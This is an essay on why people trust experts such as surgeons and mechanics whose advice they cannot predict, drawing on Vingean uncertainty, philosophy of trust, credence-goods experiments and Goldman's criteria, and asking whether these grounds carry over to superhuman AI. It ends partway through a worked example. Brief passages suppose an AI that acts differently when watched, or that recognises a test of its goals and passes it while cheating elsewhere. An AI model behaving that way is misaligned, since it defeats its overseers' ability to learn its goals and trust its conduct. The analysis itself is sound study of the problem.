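# How people trust experts whose advice they cannot predict, and whether the same methods would work for superhuman AI

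## Relying on experts whose advice cannot be predicted

People routinely rely on doctors, lawyers and engineers whose advice they could not have worked out for themselves and can check only in part. Economists and lawyers have long studied this dependence, and most societies have built institutions around it, such as licensing, malpractice law and professional duties of loyalty. People may come to depend similarly on superhuman AI, meaning an AI system that outperforms the best human experts in the field where it advises or acts. Nobody could say in advance what such a system would choose. But people also trust human experts without being able to predict their advice, which suggests that unpredictability alone does not rule out good grounds for trusting an AI's goals. How far the comparison holds depends on why people trust human experts.

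Gail Lane, of Victoria, British Columbia, went blind at 64, when an anti-seizure drug set off an immune reaction that scarred her corneas. A decade later, surgeons offered to restore her sight using one of her own teeth. In February 2025, a team at Mount Saint Joseph Hospital in Vancouver pulled the tooth, fixed a plastic lens inside it and sewed it into her cheek, where tissue grew around it for three months. In May they stitched it over her left eye. According to Providence Health Care's *First three Canadian “tooth-in-eye patients” regain sight after rare surgery* (2025), by mid-July she could make out her partner's guide dog, and then her partner, whom she had never seen.

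When she heard of the operation, her first thought was "What do you mean you use a tooth?", according to ZME Science. Surgeons use a tooth because the body often absorbs a synthetic implant or pushes it out, as the review *Prosthetic Corneal Surgery* explains, whereas dentin, the hard tissue of a tooth, can hold a plastic lens without rejection. A patient would be unlikely to know that. When the Italian surgeon Benedetto Strampelli introduced the idea in 1963, even his colleagues were sceptical, according to another review, *Keratoprosthesis*.

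Lane's surprise was extreme, but clients usually can't fully predict an expert's advice. If they could, they would have no reason to pay for it, though they might still need the expert's signature or manual skill. In routine cases, clients may guess the advice correctly. But a patient who rightly expects antibiotics is still paying partly for the doctor's ability to notice the one visit when antibiotics would be a mistake, and she can't tell beforehand which visit that will be.

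Economists call the person who delegates a task the *principal* and the one who carries it out, with information or interests of their own, the *agent*. (Writers on AI also use "agent" more loosely, for anything that chooses actions.) An *information asymmetry* exists when one of them knows something relevant to their dealings that the other does not. Lane's surgeon knew which operations suit a scarred cornea, and during the surgery he knew what he was doing to her eye. The difficulty arises when the agent both knows more than the principal and has different interests. The agent's knowledge does her no harm if they want exactly the same thing, and she has little to fear from different interests if she can see everything and refuse what does not serve her. The problem is worst with what economists call *credence goods*, where the client often cannot tell even afterwards whether she got the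 right service.

### Vinge's principle and Deep Blue

An author cannot write out the thoughts of a character much cleverer than himself. The novelist Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else", in a passage quoted on the forum LessWrong's page about Vingean uncertainty.

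*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, states the general version, which is that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. Suppose you could predict exactly where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move in every position. Then you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. So if Deep Blue plays better than you do, you cannot predict all its moves. Its programmers gave up the ability to foresee its play in order to build something that played better than they could.

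They did know that the program chose its moves in order to win. The stronger they made it, the more confident they could be that it would win, and the less they could say about its next move. This is called *Vingean uncertainty*. Someone who knows a more capable agent's goal can be confident about the outcome of its actions without being able to predict the actions themselves.

The LessWrong page makes the idea precise with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down a probability for every legal move. RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your predictions for the two players are therefore identical, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. Deep Blue plays whichever move it estimates will give it the best chance of winning, so if you give an odd-looking move a 2% chance, you are giving a 2% chance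 that Deep Blue rates it above every alternative. If Deep Blue then plays it, the move is most likely better than it looked to you. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it has picked a bad move by chance.

So surprise is not evidence of skill. A commenter on the essay *Expected Creative Surprises* makes the same point about an opponent who moves at random, noting that you cannot predict the moves, and the more they surprise you, the surer you become of winning. The point also applies to a program that searches as deeply as Deep Blue for the moves most likely to *lose*. It would be just as hard to predict, and a spectator who mistook it for Deep Blue would confidently expect the wrong result. Likewise, whether a surgeon's surprising recommendation should raise or lower a patient's opinion of him depends on what she already has reason to believe about his ability and aims.

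Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, explains in *Belief in Intelligence* what one must know to predict the result of someone's actions without being able to predict the actions themselves. In his example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He cannot predict the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. To do so, he must know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, and that the friend plans well enough and knows the city well enough to get him there. If he did not know what the friend wanted, he could not predict that they would reach the airport, however well the friend drove.

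The two assumptions can fail separately. Deep Blue's programmers knew it had the goal they intended, but that did not tell them whether it played well enough to achieve it. In February 1996 it lost its first match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by four games to two. It won the rematch in 1997, but Murray Campbell, one of its builders, remembered worrying during the last game that the program was misunderstanding something while its confidence estimates climbed, according to the University of Alberta's *Murray Campbell and Kasparov's blue day*.

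They knew the goal was to win because they had written the search procedure and could reason from how it worked. One of Yudkowsky's commenters holds that this inside knowledge isn't necessary. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C by switching the heating on and off at moments nobody can forecast. An observer who sees the temperature stay steady while the switching varies can infer that something in the box is regulating it, without opening the box. This seems right within limits, and it is roughly how people infer each other's purposes. But the inference only covers outcomes the observer can recognise, in conditions like those already observed, and a person, unlike a thermostat, can act differently when someone is watching.

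Vinge's principle fails for noughts and crosses, because an ordinary adult can play it perfectly. A reader of Arbital's entry objects that one could in theory predict Deep Blue's every move by running its program with pencil and paper. That is true, but the principle concerns prediction without machine aid, and nobody has time to run the program by hand.

The inability to predict also comes in degrees. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses "strong" for cases where people could not recognise a plan as good even if they saw it in advance, because it depends on facts they lack. Its example is an eleventh-century householder looking at a sketch of an air conditioner. Lane's case was milder, because she could see why a tooth might work once someone had told her about dentin and rejection. Even the householder could feel the cool air if somebody built the machine and ran it. People who cannot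 judge a plan may still be able to judge its result, but only after the plan has been carried out, which may be a serious risk when the plan is an operation on their only treatable eye.

### Competence, goodwill and mere reliance

In the airport story, the friend must both be able to drive and mean well, and philosophers of trust make the same distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, to trust someone is to rely on them to be competent at something and willing to do it, while being open to betrayal. Greater competence does not make up for a lack of goodwill and may make the problem worse, since a skilled surgeon with bad aims is better able to hide them.

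In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance. Trust, on her account, is reliance on another's good will, and she describes it as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they were counting on his habits, not his goodwill towards them. Similarly, shoppers who no longer trust strangers not to poison the food on the shelves may still buy it, relying on other people's fear of the security guards.

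In Baier's examples, clients must let experts such as surgeons and plumbers decide how to put things right. This discretion allows an expert who acts carelessly, or against the client's interests, to pass the result off as an honest judgement that turned out badly, and so keep the client's trust. Baier concludes that clients trust experts to use their discretion competently and without malice, which includes not misleading them about how they used it. She adds that good intentions are not enough if the expert exceeds the task. For example, a babysitter who decides to repaint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he meant well.

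Not everyone agrees that goodwill is what distinguishes trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objections that people trust strangers without assuming the strangers have any goodwill, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. According to "risk-assessment" theories, people trust someone whenever they judge the risk of relying on that person to be low, regardless of motives.

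For the comparison with AI, it probably does not matter whether an expert feels warmly towards the client, so a simpler version of Baier's distinction is enough. A client may be confident that the expert is trying to achieve what she wants, or only that the expert will behave acceptably, for whatever reason. Good behaviour does not settle which kind of confidence is warranted. In the encyclopedia's example, an employer treats the women on his staff well because he enjoys daydreaming about them. He is reliable for as long as that lasts, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason. *Verifying goals* means getting good evidence of what an agent is trying to achieve, as distinct from checking one piece of its work or deterring it from misbehaving.

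### Three grounds for relying on an expert

Clients who rely on experts sensibly do so on some mixture of three grounds.

- **Checking the advice.** The client, or someone acting for her, examines the recommendation itself. Lane could ask why the surgeons wanted a tooth and look up how earlier patients had fared. In a 2022 study of 59 patients, described by Smithsonian magazine's *Surgeons Are Conducting Rare ‘Tooth-in-Eye’ Surgeries to Restore Vision to Blind Patients*, 94% of the teeth were still in place at the end of a follow-up that averaged almost 30 years.
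- **Evidence about the expert.** The client looks at the person giving the advice. Greg Moloney, who led Lane's surgery, had done about seven of these operations in Australia before the first Canadian ones, according to Providence Health Care's *Canada’s first “tooth-in-eye” surgeries aim to restore BC patients’ sight* (2025).
- **Constraints.** Lawsuits, licensing boards and the loss of future patients make betrayal costly whatever the expert wants, so long as the expert minds the cost.

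Only evidence about the expert helps us judge what the expert's goals are. If Lane had confirmed that the operation was right for her, she would have had reason to go ahead even with a surgeon who cared only about the fee. A threat of ruin would make a callous surgeon behave well too, so good conduct under that threat does little to distinguish a callous surgeon from a kind one. Constraints may even replace trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that, past a certain point, the more we monitor and constrain people, the less we are trusting them.

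The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because a client who checks an expert's advice fifty times and finds it sound each time has gathered evidence about the expert. Most of what clients know about their experts concerns skill. A patient can learn a good deal from Moloney's seven earlier operations about whether he could do an eighth, but much less about why he would recommend one. Patients generally assume that a surgeon has ordinary human motives and seldom investigate further.

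### The argument from experts

The comparison with AI can now take the form of an argument.

1. Clients cannot predict the advice of their experts.
2. Clients often trust their experts with good reason.
3. So unpredictability alone does not rule out justified trust.
4. The grounds of that trust carry over to superhuman AI.

If all of this holds, people could have good reason to trust a superhuman AI whose choices they cannot predict.

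The step to (3) is valid. The rejected claim is that A lacks good reason to trust B *whenever* A cannot predict B's choices, so one person who cannot predict an expert but trusts that expert with good reason is enough to refute it. Both conditions must hold in the same case. If clients had good reason for trust only when they could have guessed the advice, (1) and (2) might both be true as rough generalisations and (3) would not follow. Cases like Lane's meet both conditions, since she had not foreseen the tooth and had respectable reasons for going ahead.

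A person can have good reason to rely on an expert and still have a bad outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *justified* trust, which rests on good evidence, from *well-grounded* trust, whose object really is trustworthy, and (2) needs only the first. The tooth operation is dangerous. *The outcomes of corneal sight rehabilitating surgery in Stevens-Johnson syndrome* cites rates of glaucoma after the surgery of between 7% and 47%. Brent Chapman, who had the surgery at about the same time as Lane, reached 20/30 vision with corrective lenses within about a week, but his implant then slipped out of line and he needed another operation. Neither the known risk nor this complication shows that he was wrong to rely on his surgeons.

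Someone might still object to (2) that clients rely on experts without trusting them. On this view, patients agree to surgery because a negligent surgeon would lose his licence, and they know almost nothing about what he wants. The objection has some merit, and it reveals a way the argument could fail. If "trust" means reliance backed by penalties in (2) but confidence in an agent's goals in the conclusion, the conclusion doesn't follow. To support a conclusion about the *goals* of a superhuman AI, the argument has to start from cases in which clients have good evidence of their experts' goals, and show that the same kind of evidence could be obtained for the AI.

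(3) also establishes little. Because it says "alone", unpredictability could still be fatal when combined with something else, such as the lack of any independent evidence about what the agent is after. Deep Blue's programmers could do without predicting its moves because they knew its goal. A person who can neither predict an agent's actions nor identify its goal has no basis for Vingean confidence.

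The real disagreement is over the remaining claim, (4). It is better treated as several claims, because each ground could carry over to superhuman AI or fail to, independently of the others. Lane could have asked another eye surgeon about her surgeon's proposal, but there is no equally skilled human to consult about advice from a system that outperforms every human expert. Patients rely heavily on the unstated assumption that doctors have ordinary human motives, which has no obvious counterpart for a machine. Penalties work only on an agent with something it minds losing. If constraints were the only ground that carried over, people could rely on a superhuman AI as Baier's shoppers rely on the guards, without having learned anything about its goals.

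## Credence goods: services the buyer cannot judge

Economists who study experts usually assume that the expert cares only about money, then look for an arrangement under which the expert would still give honest advice. If one exists, clients could rely on experts without trusting their motives.

In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished *search goods*, such as coats, which buyers can judge by inspecting them before they pay, from *experience goods*, such as wine, which buyers can judge only by using them. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added *credence goods* in 1973. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) defines these as goods whose seller knows more than the buyer about which quality the buyer needs. For example, a driver whose car runs again after an expensive repair can't tell whether a cheaper one would have fixed it.

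*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) notes that some economists also use the term for goods such as dolphin-friendly tuna. The shopper knows which tuna she wants but cannot check that she got it, whereas a patient does not know which treatment she needs, though she can usually tell afterwards whether she feels better.

*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) uses the example of a leaking car radiator to show how an expert can exploit a buyer who cannot judge the service. Suppose the mechanic can replace either a gasket or the whole radiator. Replacing only the gasket when the radiator is broken is *undertreatment*, and the car soon leaks again. Replacing the radiator when a gasket would have been enough is *overtreatment*. Replacing the gasket but billing for a radiator is *overcharging*.

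The driver will discover undertreatment because the car still leaks. She may never discover overtreatment or overcharging, since a car with a needless new radiator runs as well as one with a new gasket. Undertreatment and overtreatment waste parts and labour. Overcharging only moves money from the driver to the mechanic, although drivers who fear it may put off repairs they need.

### A market with two problems and two treatments

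Dulleck and Kerschbamer built a small model of these markets. It is easiest to follow with the numbers that they and Matthias Sutter later used in a laboratory experiment.

Suppose there are four clients and several competing experts. Each client has either a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and does not know which. Solving either kind is worth 10 to her. An expert can provide a cheap treatment, which costs him 2 and solves only small problems, or an expensive one, which costs him 6 and solves both kinds. Each expert posts a whole-number price for each treatment before he sees any clients. Each client looks at the prices and decides whether to visit an expert. If she stays away, she gets 1.6. If she visits one, he diagnoses her problem without error, treats her and sends a bill.

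An unrestrained expert earns the most by giving everyone the cheap treatment and charging the higher of his two prices. The client can work this out. The cheap treatment will solve her problem half the time, so it is worth 5 to her on average. She will come only if she expects to gain at least 1.6, so she will pay at most 3.4. Experts undercut one another until the price reaches 3, because a price of 2 would only cover their costs. At a price of 3, each client gains 2 on average and her expert gains 1. Four clients and their experts together gain 12, and no client with a big problem has it solved.

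*Verifiability* means that the client can observe which treatment the expert provided, though not whether she needed it. The expert can no longer give her the cheap treatment and bill her for the expensive one. His choice of treatment now depends on his *markups*, meaning the price of each treatment minus its cost. The model predicts that competing experts will charge 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, a markup of 1 on each. An expert who earns the same either way has no reason to misreport what he finds, so he gives each client the treatment she needs. Her problem is always solved, and she pays 5 on average, which leaves her with 5. The expert earns 1 per client, so the combined gain to clients and experts is 24 across four clients.

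In this model, *liability* means that the expert must provide a treatment that solves the client's problem. If she can't observe the treatment, he will still charge the higher price whichever one he provides. But he will not overtreat her, because the expensive treatment would cost him 4 more without bringing in more money. His costs average 4, so competition drives his higher price down to 5. The client gains 5, the expert gains 1 on average, and the total is again 24. He may well tell a client with a small problem that she had a big one, but the lie does her little harm because she expected to pay 5 when she decided to come.

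In the original experiment, sellers also received 1.6 if they served nobody. At a markup of 1, a seller would therefore have earned less from one client than from none, but more from two. Dulleck and colleagues predicted that competing sellers would randomise their prices, posting those given above about 84% of the time and higher ones otherwise. They predicted no trade where each client could deal with only one seller and neither rule applied, because clients would pay no more than 3 and the seller would earn less at that price than the 1.6 he could get by serving nobody.

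### Why equal markups remove the motive to lie

Suppose an expert who charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one tries to attract clients by lowering the expensive price to 6. He now earns 1 on the cheap treatment and nothing on the expensive one, so he will give everyone the cheap one. A client who understands this expects to gain 2 from him instead of 5, and she goes elsewhere. If he lowers the cheap price to 2 instead, he will give everyone the expensive treatment at 7, and she expects to gain only 3.

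Even an expert without rivals would choose equal markups, because clients who expect overtreatment or undertreatment offer less, which lowers his profit. He could charge 6 and 10, earning 4 on each treatment, and clients would still come because they would keep 2 on average. If his prices gave him a reason to overtreat everyone, clients would pay no more than 8, leaving him 2. If his prices gave him a reason to undertreat everyone, clients would pay no more than 3, leaving him 1.

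Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that the market prevents harmful fraud at no cost when either liability or verifiability holds, along with two further assumptions. The first, *homogeneity*, is that clients are equally likely to have a big problem and value a solution equally. The second, *commitment*, is that a client who gets a diagnosis must accept treatment from the same expert, which is roughly what happens when a second diagnosis would be expensive. By dropping the assumptions one at a time, they reproduce many of the failures that earlier economists had found. In some of those earlier models, for example, clients can leave after a diagnosis, and they waste money on repeated diagnoses.

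The proof for verifiability also requires the client to know what each treatment costs the expert, so that she can compare his markups. Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede that this is a very strong assumption. They suggest that garages which charge the same hourly rate for every repair may be a real example of equal markups. That seems right for a garage with a full order book, because the mechanic could spend the same hour on another car at the same rate. But a mechanic with an empty afternoon still earns more by finding more work.

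Equal markups also leave the expert indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Dulleck and Kerschbamer have to assume that an indifferent expert does the right thing, and they add that a slight feeling of guilt would have the same effect. An expert who slightly wished his clients harm could act on that wish without losing any profit.

To make an expert indifferent between two recommendations, whoever sets the markups has to know what the expert wants. With a mechanic, profit is a reasonable guess. If nobody knew what an AI system was trying to achieve, nobody could arrange its rewards so that it gained nothing by misleading its clients. Equal markups therefore cannot replace evidence about an agent's goals, because setting them requires some of that evidence.

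### The experiment of 2011

Dulleck and colleagues tested the model on 936 undergraduates. The students played in groups of four sellers and four clients, kept their roles for all 16 rounds, and earned €14 each on average. The experimenters varied four features: liability, verifiability, whether clients could recognise sellers they had dealt with before (labelled "reputation"), and whether clients could choose among sellers (labelled "competition"). Each feature was either present or absent, which gave 16 conditions.

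In the table, the first figure is the percentage of clients who traded. The second is efficiency, the percentage of the possible gains that participants achieved. Gains are measured relative to what everyone would get by staying out of the market.

| | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation only | Competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | 45 / 18 | 63 / 27 | 73 / 13 | 85 / 14 |
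| Verifiability | 50 / 16 | 60 / 30 | 88 / 34 | 93 / 46 |
| Liability | 82 / 84 | 76 / 72 | 99 / 92 | 98 / 96 |
| Liability and verifiability | 82 / 81 | 76 / 71 | 98 / 88 | 99 / 93 |

The theory predicted full efficiency under either rule. In the first column, liability came fairly close, at 84%, but verifiability did no better than having no rule. The theory also predicted that the market without rules would collapse, but some clients kept trading in it, even though they earned 1.0 a round on average and could have had 1.6 by staying away. They learned slowly. Even after an undertreatment, 32% traded again in the next round, compared with 57% after a satisfactory treatment.

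Undertreatment caused most of the harm. In the first column, sellers gave the cheap treatment to 53% of clients with big problems when neither rule applied, and to 60% under verifiability. When sellers could overcharge, they did so in 88% of cases with neither rule and 75% with liability alone. The overtreatment rate never exceeded 6%.

The experiment's design guaranteed part of liability's success. Under that rule, sellers could not give the cheap treatment for a big problem, whereas a real liability rule relies on courts to establish afterwards what went wrong. The more informative finding is that clients came in large numbers once they had this protection, and that sellers seldom overtreated them, though they still could. Clients also paid more under liability, with an average bill of 7.8 compared with 7.1 when neither rule applied.

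Verifiability failed largely because sellers did not choose the theory's recommended equal-markup prices, which were 6 and 10 in the first column. They posted equal markups in only about 4% of cases, and most often chose prices of 6 and 8. If the seller is honest, those prices split the gains equally between him and the buyer, with 4 each when the problem is small and 2 each when it is big. But he also earns 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one, which gives him a reason to undertreat.

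Competition lowered prices by about two points and brought in more clients, but it did not make sellers more honest. With neither rule in force, undertreatment was 53% without competition and 73% with it. The 2011 paper found no clear effect of competition on undertreatment, but *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017), a survey of later work, calls this increase significant. The survey also describes a 320-participant experiment in which sellers undertreated and overcharged more when they competed on price than when prices were fixed.

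People often advise drivers to ask a mechanic for the old parts to verify the repair. Dulleck and Kerschbamer opened their 2006 article with that advice, but after the experiment, they and Sutter concluded that verifiability was practically no help. Kerschbamer and Sutter also observe that a dishonest mechanic could hand over old parts from another car.

Because students may not behave like experts, Kerschbamer, Sutter and others had 96 car mechanics play the sellers and compared them with 140 students in the same role. Liability again raised efficiency, and verifiability again made no noticeable difference. The mechanics at first overtreated more often than the students, perhaps out of professional habit, since drivers notice when a repair is too small but not when it is too large. The gap shrank with further play. Researchers have since tried language models in the sellers' role.

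### Taxis, dentists and computer repairs

Outside the laboratory, researchers can catch dishonest experts by sending them clients whose needs the researchers already know.

Kerschbamer and Sutter describe an experiment they ran in Athens with Loukas Balafoutas and others, published in 2013. Undercover passengers took 348 taxi rides on 16 routes. They travelled in threes, leaving the same stand one after another for the same destination. The first passenger named the destination in Greek and said nothing else. The second added, also in Greek, that he did not know the city, and the third said the same as the second in English. Each carried a GPS logger, so the researchers could measure detours and calculate the correct fare for the route the driver took.

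The researchers expected drivers to take detours with anyone who did not know the city, but to overcharge mainly the English speaker, because fares are regulated nationally and a Greek from another town would know the system. Both predictions came true. Drivers took both kinds of stranger on significantly longer routes than the locals, with detours of about 5% of the distance. They overcharged 23% of the passengers who spoke English and 6% of those who spoke Greek. Overcharging added about €3 to the fare, while a detour added less than €1 on average.

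Some drivers may have overcharged foreigners because they cared less about them, rather than because foreigners knew less. Kerschbamer and Sutter admit that the design cannot separate these explanations. Also, 77% of the English speakers paid the correct fare. The model would predict much more cheating, because a driver was unlikely to meet the passenger again and kept any extra money.

In a Swiss field experiment that Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel published in 2020, one patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that 50 of the dentists (27.8%) recommended treatment. Dentists did so significantly more often when the patient appeared to be of low social status. The researchers counted all 50 recommendations as fraudulent. Some of the dentists may have honestly misjudged the patient's teeth, but honest error does not easily explain the effect of status,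 since the teeth were the same.

In a 2016 study, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter took computers to repair shops in Austria and told some of the shops that an insurer would pay. Those shops charged about 80% more, according to *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets. An experiment* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2023). Most of the fraud they found was exaggerated working time, though some shops also replaced parts that worked. The shops seem to have counted on insured owners having less reason to question the bill.

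These experiments suggest that many experts respond to what they think the client knows and how closely the client will check their work. Similar patterns appear among real patients. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study of seven major operations, in which the average person was a third more likely to have one than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This gap does not prove that surgeons overtreated ordinary patients, because doctors' families may differ from other people in health and in their attitudes to surgery.

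### Why many experts are more honest than the model predicts

Even in the laboratory market with no rules, 27% of sellers gave every client the right treatment over the 16 rounds. Some of these records are short, since the average seller served only about seven clients. But a purely selfish seller would have given the cheap treatment every time, and only 29% of sellers did.

*How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck, 2015) explains this by social preferences, meaning that sellers care about the client's income as well as their own. To find out what individual sellers cared about, the researchers ran a new experiment with 128 participants, half of them sellers, in which the computer set the prices.

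The most revealing prices were 4 and 8, with verifiability in force. The seller then earns 2 whichever treatment he gives. A client with a small problem gains 6 from the cheap treatment and 2 from the expensive one. A client with a big problem gains 2 from the expensive treatment and loses 4 with the cheap one. A seller who wants the client to do well will give her the right treatment in both cases. A seller who mainly dislikes inequality will give her the expensive one in both cases, because it makes their incomes equal. A spiteful seller will give her the wrong one in both cases.

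A seller who cared only about his own income might do any of these things. The experimenters therefore also varied the price of the cheap treatment while keeping the other at 8, so that some sellers had to give up money to help or hurt the client. They had enough consistent data to classify 53 sellers. Fewer than a quarter fitted the standard assumption that people maximise their own income first and help the client only when it costs them nothing. Most behaved as if they cared about total gains or equality. A minority were spiteful or competitive.

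This mixture can explain both surprises in the 2011 results. When neither rule applies, a selfish seller already treats the client as badly as he can. Spiteful sellers can do no worse, while kind ones do better, so the market does better than the theory predicts. With verifiability and equal markups, the theory predicts that a selfish seller will behave perfectly, so kind sellers cannot improve on him, but envious and spiteful ones can do worse. In the 2011 experiment, sellers who posted equal markups under verifiability overtreated in about 40% of the cases where they could.

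Liability works better across this variety of motives. It makes undertreatment impossible, and a seller who overtreats a client instead of overcharging her loses money without affecting her. Kerschbamer and colleagues therefore recommend institutions that work for many kinds of people over ones that are perfect for a single kind. Kerschbamer and Sutter suggest that where liability is impractical, clients should give more weight to experts' attitudes towards them, and not choose by training alone.

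The prices of 4 and 8 give a modest way to check the seller's goals. He earns the same whichever treatment he provides, so his choice is evidence of what he wants for the client. But passing this test had no further consequences for the seller. If clients used it to pick their experts, a selfish seller would have a reason to treat them well at those prices and then cheat them at others. The test would have the same weakness with an AI system that could recognise it and had something to gain by passing.

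### Experts who are unsure themselves

So far the expert has always known exactly what was wrong. Balafoutas and colleagues dropped this assumption in an experiment with 576 students. A solved problem was worth 150, the treatments cost 20 and 60, and the chance of a big problem was 40%. Clients could see which treatment they received, and experts had to pay 50 in compensation to any client they undertreated. Some experts received a perfect diagnosis, some received one that was right 70% of the time, and others chose how much to spend on accuracy.

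Experts followed their diagnosis in 76.8% of cases when it was perfect and in 70.4% when it was 70% accurate. Equal markups no longer guarantee good behaviour when the diagnosis may be wrong. When the less accurate diagnosis indicates a small problem, there is still a 22% chance that the problem is big, so an expert who gives the cheap treatment expects to pay about 11 in compensation. The expensive treatment has the same markup without that risk, so a selfish expert will give it to everyone.

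This is slightly wasteful. When a client's diagnosis indicates a small problem, the expensive treatment costs 40 more to provide and is worth about 33 more to her on average, because the diagnosis may be wrong. If the diagnosis were slightly less accurate, giving everyone the expensive treatment would be the right policy. Balafoutas and colleagues accept that an expert who ignores such a diagnosis may be acting out of caution for the client.

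Experts who could buy a more accurate diagnosis usually bought too little accuracy. A perfect diagnosis cost 10 and was worth the money to the expert and client combined, but experts chose it only about 14% of the time. They most often chose 80% accuracy. Experts who had shown more generosity in an earlier test towards people better off than themselves spent more on diagnosis. When an insurer paid the client's bill, experts spent less on diagnosis and followed it less often. Insurance still raised efficiency overall, because more clients came.

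An uncertain diagnosis makes it harder to infer an expert's motives from his advice. If a client later learns that she did not need the expensive treatment, the expert may have wanted the larger fee, feared having to pay compensation, saved money on the diagnosis, or taken proper care and been wrong. For the same reason, the recommendations of the 50 Swiss dentists are not enough to show which of them were dishonest.

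## How a layperson can judge an expert

If one dentist wants to drill and another finds nothing wrong, the patient has to decide which to believe without knowing any dentistry. The philosopher John Hardwig held in 1985 that a layperson can know something on an expert's word without having the expert's reasons for it. But he also called such reliance blind, as Alvin Goldman reports in *Experts* (2001).

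Goldman thinks it goes too far to call a layperson's trust in an expert "blind". A patient may not know her dentist's reasons for thinking that a tooth is decayed but still have grounds for thinking that they are good reasons. If she knows that he has just studied an X-ray and that his earlier diagnoses turned out well, she has good reason to believe his diagnosis even though she cannot check it.

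### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman suggests five places a layperson could look for such reasons when two experts contradict each other: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of the two (including credentials), the experts' own interests and biases, and their past records.

A layperson has trouble judging experts by their arguments. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if the layperson cannot tell whether it is true and *exoteric* if she can. Much of an expert's argument is esoteric, and she is also badly placed to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. She can still watch how experts debate. If one answers every point and the other never manages to answer back, Goldman counts that as some evidence that the first knows more. But skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression without knowing more. A superhuman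 AI could probably win the debate whichever side it took, so its winning would be weak evidence that it was right.

Agreement among other experts helps only if they reached their views at least partly independently, since disciples who merely repeat a guru's view add no evidence for it. To rely on credentials, a layperson needs some reason to think that the people who issued them can recognise competence.

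Interests are the only item on the list that directly concerns what the expert wants. If only one of two experts has a reason to mislead a layperson, and she knows nothing else about them, she should favour the other. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may be because companies chose to fund research on their more promising drugs.

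This evidence is of little use when both experts have something to gain, or when a whole field shares a bias, such as overstating results to attract funding. Like equal markups, it also works only if people know what tempts the expert, and they might not know that about an AI system.

### Claims that become checkable later

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence a layperson can use, but it is unclear how a patient who cannot judge dentistry could tell whether her dentist's earlier opinions were right.

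He answers that a statement can be esoteric at one time, when only experts can judge it, and exoteric at another, when anyone can. He imagines someone announcing in 2000 that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Anyone but an astronomer could only guess whether that is true, but on the day, people in Santa Fe will be able to see for themselves. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, onlookers can conclude that she has a method, even if they never learn what it is.

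Most people could not say what would fix a broken air conditioner, but they can tell whether it works after the engineer has left. If a doctor chooses from tens of thousands of drugs and her patients repeatedly recover faster than untreated ones, luck is an unlikely explanation. Once a few experts have proved themselves, laypeople have some reason to accept their opinion of colleagues and trainees.

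Laypeople often cannot check an expert's track record. Jurors, for instance, have no chance to investigate expert witnesses. Laypeople also learn less from a track record when the expert sells credence goods, such as car repairs, because they can never check some of the expert's claims. A mechanic could have a perfect record of working cars while selling half his customers repairs they didn't need, and the drivers might never find out.

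### Letting the expert choose

Suppose the client is satisfied that an expert knows more than she does. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) define deference exactly in *Deference Done Better*. She defers to the expert if she would rather have any decision made with his probabilities than with her own, which they compare to giving someone power of attorney.

They show that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call *total trust*. Take any uncertain quantity X, such as the amount a repair will save, and any number t. Write C(X) for the client's estimate of X and E(X) for the expert's, where an estimate is an average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. The client totally trusts the expert if, for every X and t,

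C(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

In words, on the supposition that the expert's estimate is at least t, her own estimate is at least t too.

One half of the proof is short. Suppose the condition fails for some gamble, so that even when the expert values it at 100 or more, the client expects it to pay only 90. Suppose also that the expert can choose for her between the gamble and a fixed sum just under 100. He will take the gamble whenever he values it at 100 or more, but in those cases the client would prefer the fixed sum, so she would not want him to choose from that menu. The other half, that total trust makes her willing to let him choose from *every* menu, takes more work.

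In the leaking car example, the driver thinks there is an even chance that the radiator has failed or that only the gasket has. If the radiator has failed, the mechanic's inspection will leave him 90% confident that it has. If only the gasket has failed, he will be 80% confident of that. Dorst and colleagues use these probabilities. A new radiator would leave the driver 2 units better off in either case. A new gasket would leave her 6 units better off if only the gasket had failed, and 4 units worse off if the radiator had.

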